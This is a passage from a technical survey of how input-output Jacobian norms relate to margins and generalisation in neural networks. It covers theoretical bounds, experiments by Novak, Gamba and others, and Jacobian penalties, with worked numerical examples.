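2. Replace that by the product of spectral norms. The Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices and of on-off matrices that cannot stretch any vector, so its spectral norm is at most this product. (The softmax, if included, cannot stretch a vector either.)
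3. Replace each spectral norm by the Frobenius norm of the same matrix, which is at least as large.

At (2, 1) in the small network, the output margin is 3 − 1 = 2, so the score is 1.414, and the Jacobian has spectral norm 2.288 throughout the neighbourhood. The two weight matrices have spectral norms √3 and √2, with product 2.449, and Frobenius norms 2 and √3, with product 3.464. At (1, 2), the output margin is 1, the score is 0.707 and the nearby Jacobian has spectral norm 1. If inputs can come from anywhere in the plane, the bounds are:

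| Score divided by | Bound at (2, 1) | Bound at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm near the input | 0.618 | 0.707 |
| Largest Jacobian norm over the convex hull | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.577 | 0.289 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.408 | 0.204 |
| *True input margin* | *0.707* | *0.707* |

At (1, 2) the local bound is exact. The other bounds are less than half the true value because they use the slope of the steepest part of the network, and (1, 2) is not in that part. The difference between the last two bounds grows quickly with depth. For five square layers of width 784, each with perpendicular rows of length 1, the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is about 17 million.

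The local bound, unlike either version of the Jacobian norm, does not depend on the scale of the logits, because rescaling the last layer multiplies the score and the logit Jacobian by the same factor.

### How large the bound is

The main term of the bound on the generalisation gap scales as γ^(−k/2), where γ is the margin and k is the dimension of the data. For ten-dimensional data, halving every margin multiplies this term by 32. The decrease from 0.618 to 0.408 in the table would multiply it by about eight.

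To see the absolute size, take ten classes and a margin one fifth of C. Leaving out the small term with δ, the bound is:

| Dimension of the data, k | Bound with 50,000 examples | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 140,000 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 14 million |
| 10 | 1,700 | 14 trillion |
| 20 | 170 million | 1.4 × 10²³ |

The gap can never exceed 1, so in four or more dimensions the bound is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information about the gap. It could still rank networks correctly, since a smaller ratio of Jacobian norm to score always gives a smaller bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that the true gaps follow the same order.

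γ is also set by the training example with the smallest margin. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, their margins cannot add up to more than D, so at least one is D/2 or less. A single mislabelled photograph with a correctly labelled near-duplicate therefore forces γ close to zero, which makes the guarantee useless for the whole network.

The bound in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) replaces K, apart from a logarithm, with the number of cells that contain at least one training example. In ten dimensions, the example above has 10¹¹ cells. If the 50,000 training examples occupied only 100 of them, the new term would be about 0.70 (with δ = 0.05) instead of 1,700. With 1,000 occupied cells, it would be about 3. The improvement therefore depends on the training images falling within a few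 balls of radius γ/2, and with small margins most images would be alone in their cells.

### Largest values and averages

The theorem uses the largest Jacobian norm in a neighbourhood of each training input, whereas Novak and colleagues average the norm over individual test inputs. The difference matters most for the probability Jacobian. The theorem also holds for probabilities, with the gap between them replacing the output margin. At (2, 1), this gap is 0.76 and the score is 0.54. The norm of the probability Jacobian is 0.42 at that point but rises to 1 at the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. Dividing the score by this larger norm gives the correct lower bound on the margin, 0.54. Using the norm at the point instead would give 1.28, well above the true margin of 0.707.

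The error from using the Jacobian norm at the point is much larger when the network is more confident. If the last layer is multiplied by ten, the norm at the point is 8 × 10⁻⁸, which would give a margin of more than eight million. The norm at the decision boundary is 10, which gives the correct bound of 0.07.

This weakens an experiment that Sokolić and colleagues offer in support of their theory. They trained fully connected networks with two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images, normalising the rows of each weight matrix. Training accuracy was essentially perfect, and test accuracy rose with depth and width even though the product of the Frobenius norms also rose. The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training images fell with depth and width, which matches the smaller gap between training and test accuracy, but the largest value at the test images rose with depth. Sokolić and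 colleagues use the values at the training images to approximate those in the neighbourhoods that the theorem requires. However, their networks end in a softmax, and some of the deeper ones separated the probabilities almost completely on every training image. The Jacobian of the probabilities is then small at those images, no matter how steep the network is between them and the decision boundary.

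Another shortcut uses the logits and their gradients at the input itself. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, describe a method that estimates a two-class network's margin by dividing the output by the length of its gradient. For the small network, this means dividing the difference between the logits by the length of that difference's gradient. At (2, 1) this gives 2/2.828 = 0.707, which is exact because no unit switches before the boundary. At (2, −1) it gives 2.236, more than the true distance of 2.121, because the second unit switches on along the path to the boundary. The estimate therefore cannot serve as a guarantee.

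Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, find the same weakness in robustness bounds generally. With the 0-1 loss, ε equals 1 if even one cell contains both a training example that the network classifies correctly and another input that it misclassifies. They show that when the classes overlap, this happens even for the best possible classifier, however the input space is divided into a finite number of cells. They replace the worst cell with an average over cells, weighted by the number of training examples in each, and one version also averages within each cell. Two of their bounds were often below 1 for networks trained on ImageNet.

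In the fully averaged version, however, if the network makes no training mistakes, the average difference in loss between a cell's training examples and its other inputs is the error rate in that cell. The sum over cells is then close to the test error that the bound is supposed to limit, and estimating this sum requires labelled data from outside the training set. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) also partitions the data space but computes its bound from the ImageNet training set alone. It obtained bounds below 1 for all 30 pretrained networks it tested.

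### Bounds based on the average Jacobian

A bound that used the average Jacobian norm directly would fit the experiments much better, and Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023) propose one in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*. Geometric complexity is the mean squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian. It differs from Novak and colleagues' measure only in squaring the norm and leaving out the softmax.

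Their proof assumes that the inputs satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which means that for some constant ρ and every function u,

variance of u ≤ ρ × mean of ‖∇u‖².

A function with small gradients on average must then stay close to its mean. This holds for Gaussian and uniform distributions but not for data in several disconnected clumps, because a function can be constant on each clump and still take different values on different clumps.

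For two classes, the network has one output f(x), whose sign gives the label. Let a₁ be a limit on the geometric complexity and a₂ a limit on the size of the mean output. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network within these limits satisfies

test error ≤ share of training examples with output margin at most γ + 12(a₂ + √(a₁ρ/δ))√π / (γn) + 3√( log(2/δ) / 2n ).

The bound does not involve a largest value or the dimension of the data, but its proof has a gap. The proof shows that one function, at one random input, is unlikely to be far from its mean, and then assumes this holds for all functions in the class and all training inputs at once.

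A counterexample shows that the gap is serious. Let the inputs be uniform in a three-dimensional cube of side 1, with one half of the cube labelled +1 and the other −1. Let f be 0.5 everywhere, except for a narrow spike down to −0.5 at every training input labelled −1. A spike of radius r has slope 1/r inside a ball of volume 4.19r³, so it adds 4.19r to the geometric complexity. With 50,000 training examples and spikes of radius one billionth, the total is about 0.0001. Rounding off the corners makes f differentiable and barely changes this total. Every training example has a margin of 0.5, yet f predicts +1 almost everywhere and is wrong on half of all new inputs. For γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the theorem would bound the test error at about 2%.

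Therefore, no bound of this kind can hold for every function with a small average Jacobian. The average might still be informative about networks produced by ordinary training, which are not flat functions with spikes, but showing this would require an argument about training, or experiments. Munn and colleagues found that geometric complexity rose with the generalisation gap as they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with both true and random labels. When they divided geometric complexity by the margin, it no longer grew over training.

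Limiting higher derivatives as well can exclude spikes. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the network's average error by its error at the training points plus a term of the form hᵐ times a Sobolev norm, which measures derivatives up to order m. Here h measures how sparsely the training points fill the space. In high dimensions, h shrinks very slowly as examples are added, so the bound again depends on the dimension of the data.

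Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, consider the class of networks whose mean squared Jacobian norm on the training set is below some limit. They bound the generalisation gap through the Rademacher complexity of this class, which measures how well its members can match random signs at the training inputs. Their loss includes the squared Jacobian norm as a penalty, and for this loss the bound also depends on the largest value that the squared norm can take. The limit on the mean depends on the training data, whereas the standard theory needs a class that is fixed in advance. Wu and Li acknowledge this and suggest treating the class as fixed for the given data.

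### Jacobians between layers

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, criticise the bound of Sokolić and colleagues for depending exponentially on the dimension of the data, and avoid this dependence by redefining the margin. They perturb every layer at once, not only the input. At layer i, they add a vector δᵢ multiplied by the length of the vector that enters the layer. The all-layer margin m is the smallest value of √(Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖²) that makes the network misclassify the example.

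For networks with no training mistakes, they prove that, up to a constant and a small extra term,

test error ≲ (Σᵢ Cᵢ) · √(mean of 1/m² over the training examples) · log²n / √n,

where Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i and grows with the size of its weights. The complexities add up across layers, whereas bounds based on the output margin usually multiply them. The reason is that a disturbance at a layer can imitate any change to that layer's weights. Replacing one layer by a similar one therefore changes the margin by no more than the distance between the two layers, whatever the later layers do.

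The Jacobian comes in because the all-layer margin is hard to compute. For networks with smooth activation functions, Wei and Ma bound 1/m by the length of a vector with one entry per weight matrix. The leading part of each entry is

(length of the vector entering the matrix) × (spectral norm of the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the matrix's output) / (output margin),

and further terms measure how quickly these Jacobians change. At (2, 1) in the small network, the leading part is 2.236 × 1.414 / 2 = 1.58 for the first matrix and 2.449 × 1 / 2 = 1.22 for the second. The vector (1.58, 1.22) has length 2, which suggests an all-layer margin of 0.5. The informal derivation again omits the factor √2 between changes in the output vector and changes in the difference between logits, and including it gives 0.35. This affects only the constant in the theorem. (The small network uses ReLUs,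 which are not smooth, so the figures illustrate the formula and prove nothing. Wei and Ma have a separate bound for ReLU networks that uses the all-layer margin itself.)

The bound uses each training example's own Jacobians and output margin, so a single example with large Jacobians or a small margin loosens it less than it would loosen the bound of Sokolić and colleagues. But the bound still depends on the weights through the Cᵢ, and its constant is unspecified. With 50,000 examples, log²n/√n is 0.52 before multiplying by the other factors, so the bound is unlikely to give a useful number for a large network.

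Wei and Ma perturbed the hidden layers during training to encourage a larger all-layer margin, and the validation error of one wide residual network on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.15% to 3.42%.

### Sensitivity to the weights

A different family of bounds uses derivatives with respect to the weights. These are easy to confuse with the input-output Jacobian, but they measure sensitivity to the weights rather than to the input. For a single linear layer f(x) = Wx, the input-output Jacobian is W, while the derivative of output i with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is xⱼ. If W is zero, the output does not respond to changes in the input, but for any nonzero input it still responds to changes in the weights.

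In deeper networks the two are linked through the first layer, because shifting the input has the same effect as some change to the first weight matrix W₁. It follows that

‖input-output Jacobian‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖Jacobian with respect to W₁‖ / ‖x‖

in spectral norms. At (2, 1) the right-hand side is 1.732 × 3.162 / 2.236 = 2.449, compared with the true value of 2.288. Low sensitivity to the weights therefore limits sensitivity to the input, as long as W₁ is not too large and x is not too small.

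Weight sensitivity matters in PAC-Bayesian bounds, which add random noise to the trained weights. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no logit by more than a quarter of the margin γ on any input. Then the test error is at most the share of training examples with output margin at most γ, plus a term that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of noisy weights from one chosen before training. More noise makes this divergence smaller, so networks that tolerate more noise get tighter bounds. In the standard version, the noise has the same size in every direction, and the bound grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms.

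In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the noise differ between directions. They introduce a sensitivity matrix A such that a weight change u changes each logit by at most ‖Au‖. The best noise is then small in the directions that A stretches most and large in those that hardly affect the output.

How much this helps depends on the choice of A. For d layers of width h and K classes, the standard bound contains the factor h log(dh) under a square root. This factor becomes h² if A treats all weights in a layer alike, and K if A keeps only K directions per layer. With ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes, these three factors are about 9,200, one million and ten. Ignoring constants, the version with K directions is about 30 times tighter than the standard bound, and the uniform version is about ten times looser.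 The tighter result holds only for networks that respond to weight changes in those few directions, and Yi and colleagues use the uniform version for the rest.

Both versions still contain the product of spectral norms, because Yi and colleagues build A, which must cover every possible input, from worst-case layer norms rather than from Jacobians measured on data. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 2, this product alone multiplies the bound by about a million, even if the network's output is nearly constant around every image it will ever be given.

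## Evidence that the Jacobian norm tracks generalisation

None of the theorems above guarantees that a network with a small average Jacobian norm generalises well, so the evidence for the norm as a complexity measure is experimental. In the founding study, Novak and colleagues compared the norm with the generalisation gap across thousands of networks that had fitted their training data.

### The founding study

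Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. The networks had no biases. They learned to classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), with each image cropped to its central 24 × 24 pixels. Each network had a random combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Width | powers of two from 1 to 65,536 |
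| Depth | from 2 to 65 |
| Activation | ReLU, ReLU6, tanh, HardTanh, HardSigmoid |
| Optimiser | SGD, momentum, Adam, RMSProp, L-BFGS |
| Learning rate | 0.01, 0.005 or 0.0005 |
| Batch size | 128 or 512 (all 50,000 images for L-BFGS) |
| Spread of the initial weights | 0.5, 1, 4 or 8 times the usual value |
| Training labels | true or random |

The optimiser is the rule that updates the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update. ReLU6 is a ReLU capped at 6. The last three activations level off for both large positive and large negative inputs.

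Most of the analysis uses only networks that reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 (2,160 networks) or at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100 (2,097 networks), so that a network cannot have a small generalisation gap because it failed to learn. The search favoured small networks to save computation, and only a few had width 65,536, all with depth 2. Novak and colleagues did not think this biased their findings, because they had also run smaller experiments that covered every combination of settings. One of these trained networks with 144 combinations of width, depth and activation on each dataset.

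They first looked at how sensitivity varies across input space. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times, drew an ellipse through three training images in pixel space, and measured the Jacobian norm at points along it, averaging over the 128 networks. The norm dropped sharply near each training image. It was higher between the images, especially when they showed different digits. On random ellipses, which pass nowhere near the data, the norm was roughly constant.

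The softmax explains part of this pattern, since it makes the probability norm tiny where the network is confident and large near decision boundaries. It cannot explain all of it, because unit switches do not depend on the softmax and were also rarer near the training images. This experiment compares places in the input space, so it cannot show which of two networks generalises better.

For that, Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks that shared every setting except one. They tested four changes:

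- true labels instead of random ones
- data augmentation (random shifts of up to four pixels and horizontal flips) instead of none
- ReLU units instead of HardSigmoid units
- small batches instead of the full training set

Each change reduced the generalisation gap and consistently reduced the Jacobian norm. The result for ReLU is surprising because its output can grow without limit, while HardSigmoid's stays between 0 and 1.

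Two of the comparisons are not fully controlled. The networks compared for batch size also differ in their optimiser, because only L-BFGS used the full training set at each update. In the augmentation comparison, few of the augmented networks reached 100% training accuracy, because they were rarely trained on the original images. Novak and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement of 100% training accuracy for this comparison and checked instead that augmentation had raised test accuracy.

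Finally, they plotted the norm against the gap for networks that differed in many settings at once. The gap rose with the norm on all four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from the large search, and MNIST and Fashion-MNIST from the smaller one. The transition count, measured on the CIFAR networks, showed no such general relationship. Novak and colleagues call the relationship between norm and gap strong, but they give scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so readers cannot compare its strength directly with later results.

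### What the scatter plots leave open

A hyperparameter can raise both the norm and the generalisation gap even if the two are not directly linked. For example, in a ReLU network with five weight matrices and no biases, starting with weights eight times larger than usual multiplies the initial logits, and their Jacobian, by 8⁵, or 32,768. If large initial weights also harm generalisation for some other reason, the norm will appear to predict the gap. Unlike the paired comparisons, the scatter plots do not hold the other settings fixed. Later studies address this by computing rank correlations while varying one hyperparameter at a time.

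The correlation could also arise because the probability norm on test images mainly reflects how often a network is unsure, as discussed earlier.

The study also covers only image classification with fully connected networks. Later work has tried other architectures and other ways of measuring sensitivity.

### Convolutional networks

Forouzesh and colleagues trained several families of convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. The noise-based measure of sensitivity described earlier had a correlation of 0.97 with test loss when both were on logarithmic scales.

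This figure is less impressive than it seems, because the networks' logits differed enormously in scale. The logarithm of the test loss reached roughly 20, a loss of hundreds of millions, whereas a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. Four of the seven groups of networks started from standard normal weights, which are far too large for wide layers and produce huge logits.

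Differences in logit scale alone can produce such a correlation. Multiplying a network's logits by a constant a multiplies the sensitivity by a² and the loss on confident mistakes by about a, so on a log-log plot of loss against sensitivity the network moves along a line with slope one half. The approximate theory of Forouzesh and colleagues predicts the same slope, because it makes test loss proportional to the square root of sensitivity. Their data would therefore fit the theory well even if the networks differed mainly in scale.

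Their result for untrained networks has a similar explanation. Sensitivity before training had a correlation of 0.976 with test loss after training, again on logarithmic scales. For standard normal weights, the expected initial sensitivity is

S = (D/K) (H/2)ᴹ σ²,

where D is the number of inputs, K the number of outputs, H the width, M the number of layers and σ² the variance of the noise. A network with four layers of 500 units and one with five layers of 165 units have almost the same value of (H/2)ᴹ, about 3.9 and 3.8 billion. After training, the two had the same sensitivity and the same test loss. However, the widely used He and Xavier methods adjust the initial weights to the size of each layer, which makes the initial sensitivity the same at every width. As Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge, it then cannot distinguish the networks.

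Comparisons over a narrower range of losses are more informative. For fully connected networks with six or seven layers and log losses between about 2.2 and 2.8, the correlation was still 0.93. For VGG and ResNet networks that reached up to 87% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, it fell to 0.648. These networks are the closest to practical ones. They are also the networks on which the probability norm hardly predicted test loss, but that result does not show how well the norm predicts the gap in accuracy.

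Forouzesh and colleagues also tried a regression task without a softmax, predicting Boston house prices with fully connected networks of three to eight layers. The correlation between log sensitivity and log squared error was 0.77. They point out that if some of the labels are random, the test loss depends on that randomness, which sensitivity cannot capture because it is computed without labels.

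### The nonlinearity coefficient

Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, remove the effect of scale by dividing the network's sensitivity by the spread of its outputs. Let J be the logit Jacobian, and let Σ_x and Σ_f be the covariance matrices of the inputs and the logits. The coefficient is

NLC = √( mean of tr(J Σ_x Jᵀ) / tr(Σ_f) ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The numerator estimates how far the output would move if the input made a jump typical of the data and the slope at the starting point held all the way. The denominator measures how much the outputs really vary. For a linear network the two are equal and the coefficient is 1. If the slopes are steep but the outputs stay within a narrow range, the slopes must keep changing direction, and the coefficient is large. Multiplying the logits by ten has no effect, and neither does changing the units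 of the pixels.

For example, a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input has slope 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean squared slope is 0.5. Its output has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The coefficient is therefore √(0.5/0.341) = 1.211.

In a deep network these factors multiply. Philipp and Carbonell consider wide networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the input of each unit to mean 0 and variance 1. For 48 layers of ReLUs, the predicted product is 1.211⁴⁸, or about 9,800. The median over ten random networks was 7,376.

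They then tested whether the coefficient of an untrained network predicts its test error after training. They generated 250 random fully connected architectures for each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and waveform-noise (a small public benchmark). The architectures varied in depth, activation, initial weights, normalisation and skip connections (links that bypass layers). They trained each architecture once at each of 40 learning rates and kept the run with the lowest validation error.

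The lowest test errors came from networks that started with a coefficient between about 1 and 3, and errors grew as the coefficient moved away from that range. Some networks with very high coefficients still reached almost zero training error on waveform-noise, one of them only with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so they could fit the data but generalised poorly. But networks whose average output was more than about 1,000 times as large as its variation across inputs did badly whatever their coefficient.

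This supports a link between sensitivity and generalisation that does not come from the scale of the logits. But the coefficient's correlation with test error was significantly lower after training than before, which weakens the case for using sensitivity to rank trained networks. The study also predicts test error across all the networks, including ones that could not fit the training set, so it does not isolate the generalisation gap.

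Philipp and Carbonell argue that Jacobian norms are unreliable because they depend on the scale of the inputs. This objection is weaker within a single study that preprocesses all its images in the same way. They also accept that most of the rival measures would have had significant predictive value in their experiment.

### Double descent

If test error rises and then falls as networks grow, a good complexity measure should do the same once the networks fit their training data. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) tested this for a version of the Jacobian norm in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without weight decay or batch normalisation, varying only the width. In some cases, they randomised 20% of the training labels. They measured the root mean square of the logit Jacobian's spectral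 norm over the training images.

The Jacobian norm rose with width up to the interpolation threshold, the smallest width at which a network classifies every training image correctly, and then fell. Test error peaked at the same width. For the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, the threshold was at width 14. Their parameter count grew from 98,730 at width 16 to 1,556,106 at width 64, yet both the norm and the test error fell over that range. Gamba and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they computed the norm on test images and on random noise.

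This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the earlier scatter plots. Only the width changes, and logit slopes on training images do not depend on how unsure the network is about test images. The problem of scale remains because Gamba and colleagues do not divide the norm by the output margin, so larger logits near the threshold could explain part of the peak.

Their measurements also suggest why wider networks are smoother. A network at the threshold has barely enough capacity to fit every example and must change its weights a great deal to do so. Wider networks fit the data sooner and with less change. In nearly every layer, the weights moved furthest from their initial values, relative to the size of those values, near the threshold. The curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights also peaked there. Gamba and colleagues prove that, close to a minimum of the squared-error loss,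 this curvature limits how fast the loss can change with the input. Novak and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation but not tested it. They proposed that small networks are pushed towards extreme weights to fit the data, while large networks have a larger number of smooth solutions available.

Within a single training run, the relationship with test error can reverse. The norm starts near zero and rises throughout training. Test error fell quickly during roughly the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data) for the convolutional networks and the first 400 for the ResNets, even as the norm rose. Comparing snapshots from this period would suggest that more sensitive networks are more accurate.

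An untrained network has a high test error but almost no generalisation gap, because it performs at about the level of guessing on both training and test images. Its norm is also small. The norm and the gap both grow as the network fits its data. A low norm is therefore a good sign only in a network that has already learned its training set, so it matters that Novak and colleagues restricted their analysis to such networks.

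Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found the same growth during training in a related measure, the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over the training inputs. On MNIST1D, a small synthetic relative of MNIST, it grew 63-fold in a fully connected network of width 256 and 40-fold in one of width 65,536. It also grew in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The growth occurred with a squared-error loss too, so it does not come only from cross-entropy pushing logits ever higher. Like Gamba and colleagues, they observed double descent in their measure as width increased.

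The bound of Sokolić and colleagues requires the largest Jacobian norm near the training inputs, and the norms at the inputs themselves may be a reasonable guide to it. In a two-dimensional example, Khromov and Singh found a largest norm of 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points covering the whole input space. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the highest norms and measured the norm at mixtures of them. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two.

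These measurements take a lot of compute on large networks. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the Jacobian for all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes almost as much compute as training a ResNet-50 once, so they used a sample of 200,000 images.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, split an input into a sequence of pieces and combine information from different pieces using a mechanism called attention. They are not piecewise linear, but they still have a Jacobian. Gamba and colleagues trained vision transformers of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and found that the logit Jacobian norm rose and fell with test error, as it did in their other networks.

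They also trained eight-layer transformers to translate from English to French, using 200,000 sentences, and from German to English. Here they measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which peaked near the interpolation threshold. This is weaker evidence for the Jacobian norm, for two reasons. First, the loss gradient also depends on how wrong the predictions are. Second, words are discrete, so they had to differentiate with respect to the vectors that represent the words. They changed the size of the model partly by changing the length of these vectors, so the gradients of different models belong to spaces of different dimension.

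Khromov and Singh tracked a vision transformer on a sample of 50,000 ImageNet images and found that its largest Jacobian norm grew during training. Because this result covers only one model, it cannot show whether the norm ranks different models by generalisation. Gamba and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, so their results leave open whether the norm can rank transformers that differ in depth, optimiser or training data.

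### Stable regions around training images

*Neural Expansion* (2026) uses the Jacobian to explain how a network classifies individual test images. It starts at a training image, moves in a straight line and records the distance at which the predicted label changes, called the generalisation interval. This is the input margin measured in one direction at a time. The theory uses the Jacobian of the last hidden layer with respect to the input. Along the input direction that belongs to its i-th singular value σᵢ,

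interval ≥ (output margin − δ) / (√c ‖W‖ σᵢ),

where W is the last weight matrix, ‖W‖ its spectral norm, c the number of classes and δ a limit on the error of the linear approximation. The guaranteed interval is therefore long in directions to which the network is insensitive.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between these intervals and test accuracy, but the data points are successive training epochs for one MNIST architecture. Over ten epochs, the average interval between training images of the same class rose from 0.76 to 1.24 (where 1 means the label stays the same all the way to the other image), and test accuracy rose from 86.2% to 91.7%. Almost any two quantities that rise steadily during training would have a correlation close to 1, so the result does not show that networks with longer intervals generalise better.

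The explanation of individual predictions has a similar weakness. *Neural Expansion* counts a test image as covered by a training image of the predicted class if the network's prediction stays the same along the line between them. Coverage was high for both correctly classified and misclassified test images, so it does not distinguish between them.

The paper also reports that adding a penalty that shortened the intervals cut test accuracy on MNIST by 12.2 points, to 75.2%. But training accuracy was only 73.9%, so the penalty made the network learn less and did not create a generalisation gap.

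The comparison between true and random labels is more relevant. With random labels, coverage on MNIST was between 17% and 24%, compared with more than 80% for ordinary training. This agrees with Novak and colleagues' finding that random labels make networks more sensitive. *Neural Expansion* also credits them with showing that the Jacobian norm falls during training, but they do not report this. In the experiments on double descent, the logit norm rose.

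### Tasks where small changes matter

Novak and colleagues think the Jacobian norm correlates with generalisation in their experiments because a small change to the pixels of a photograph rarely changes what it shows. They warn against assuming that the correlation holds for tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may change the correct answer.

Parity is an extreme case. The input is a string of bits, and the label is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so flipping any bit changes the label. Suppose a network is trained on 100 strings of 20 bits and correctly labels all 1,048,576 possible strings with an output margin of at least m. Between two strings that differ in one bit, which are a distance of 1 apart, the difference between the two logits changes by at least 2m. Its slope must therefore be at least 2m somewhere on the line between them.

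A network that only memorises the training set can be smoother. There is a 91% chance that no two of the 100 training strings differ in just one bit. Any two with different labels then differ in at least three bits, so they are at least √3 apart. A function whose slope never exceeds 2m/√3, or about 1.15m, can fit them all with margin m. Such a function tends to give an unseen string the same label as nearby training strings, which is wrong whenever they differ in one bit. The steeper of two networks that fit the training data would then have no generalisation gap while the smoother one had a large gap, which is the reverse of the usual relationship.

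The nonlinearity coefficient gives a similar result without depending on scale. If the bits are coded as −1 and 1, their product is their parity. Each partial derivative of the product is −1 or 1 at every string, so the squared length of the gradient is n, the number of bits. Each bit has variance 1, and so does the product, so the coefficient is √n. For 20 bits this is about 4.5, above the range of 1 to 3 that Philipp and Carbonell found best for untrained networks on their three datasets.

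The probability norm could still rank the two networks correctly. It would be close to zero at every string for a network that has learned parity and is confident of its answers, even if the logits change steeply between strings. It would be larger for a network that has memorised the training set and is unsure about unseen strings.

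## Whether lowering the Jacobian norm improves generalisation

Networks with a small Jacobian norm could generalise well for several reasons. Low sensitivity might itself prevent mistakes on new images. It might also be a by-product of learning the right rule, since a network that assigns high probability to the correct answers on test images has a small probability norm there. Or a third factor, such as the size of the initial weights, might control both the norm and generalisation. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by adding a penalty that lowers the norm during training and checking whether test accuracy rises. They have also studied why training without the penalty gives a smaller norm in some settings than in others.

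### From double backpropagation to Jacobian penalties

Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation in 1991. It trains a network on the usual loss plus the squared length of that loss's gradient with respect to the input. According to Varga and colleagues, slow hardware and a lack of software for symbolic differentiation limited the original tests to networks with two hidden layers.

In 2011, Rifai and colleagues used a related penalty in autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it from the code. Their contractive autoencoder penalises the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the encoder, the part that computes the code. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* describes the aim as learning robust features. Sokolić and colleagues then applied the penalty to a whole classifier, because their margin theorem implies that the Jacobian should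 be small near the training images.

In the version of Hoffman and colleagues, training minimises

mean over the batch of [ cross-entropy + (λ/2) ‖J(x)‖² ],

where J is the logit Jacobian, the norm is the Frobenius norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sokolić and colleagues penalise the probability Jacobian instead. That Jacobian nearly vanishes once the network is confident, so their penalty fades as training succeeds. Double backpropagation has the same weakness.

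Varga and colleagues compared gradient penalties on MNIST with 200 training images per class. Test accuracy was 97.63% with the probability penalty, 97.76% with the logit penalty and 97.79% with a randomised estimate of the logit penalty. Only the difference between the probability penalty and the randomised estimate was statistically significant. Double backpropagation also did well on MNIST, but on a small version of CIFAR-100 its accuracy was 48.72%, compared with 49.56% without a gradient penalty.

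### How the penalty changes the weights

The penalty is built from derivatives with respect to the input, and training has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, this second derivative has a simple form, because a tiny change in the weights almost never switches a unit on or off. Write J = AWB, where W is the weight matrix of one layer, B is the Jacobian of everything before it and A is the Jacobian of everything after it. Then

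gradient of ½‖J‖² with respect to W = AᵀJBᵀ.

(The formula that Sokolić and colleagues print lacks the factor Bᵀ, so it is correct only for the first layer.)

For the first layer of the small network at (2, 1), A is W₂ and B is the identity. The gradient has rows (2, −1), (0, 1) and (2, −1). One step of size 0.1 on the penalty alone, with λ = 1, changes W₁ to rows (0.8, 0.1), (0, 0.9) and (0.8, −0.9). The norm of the logit Jacobian falls from 2.449 to 2.002, and the output margin falls from 2 to 1.5. The step makes the network less sensitive but leaves the nearest decision boundary at the line x₁ = x₂, so the input margin stays at 0.707. In real training, the cross-entropy term counteracts the loss of output margin, which favours changes that make the logits less sensitive to the input while keeping them apart.

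Sokolić and colleagues found that the exact penalty, which needs one backward pass per class, made each training step on MNIST ten times slower. For residual networks they used a faster version that treats the input of each layer as fixed and penalises the gradient of one randomly chosen output with respect to that input. This version increased training time on ImageNet by 58%. It does not measure the input-output Jacobian, so the results for residual networks are only indirect evidence about the norm.

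### Test accuracy on clean images

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first without the penalty and then with it. The number of training images is in brackets.

| Study | Data and network | Small training set | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolić and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 94.00 → 96.03 (1,000) | 99.10 → 99.35 (50,000) |
| Sokolić and colleagues | LaRED hand gestures, convolutional | 61.40 → 63.56 (2,000) | 97.18 → 97.54 (50,000) |
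| Sokolić and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 60.86 → 66.15 (2,500) | 87.44 → 88.95 (50,000) |
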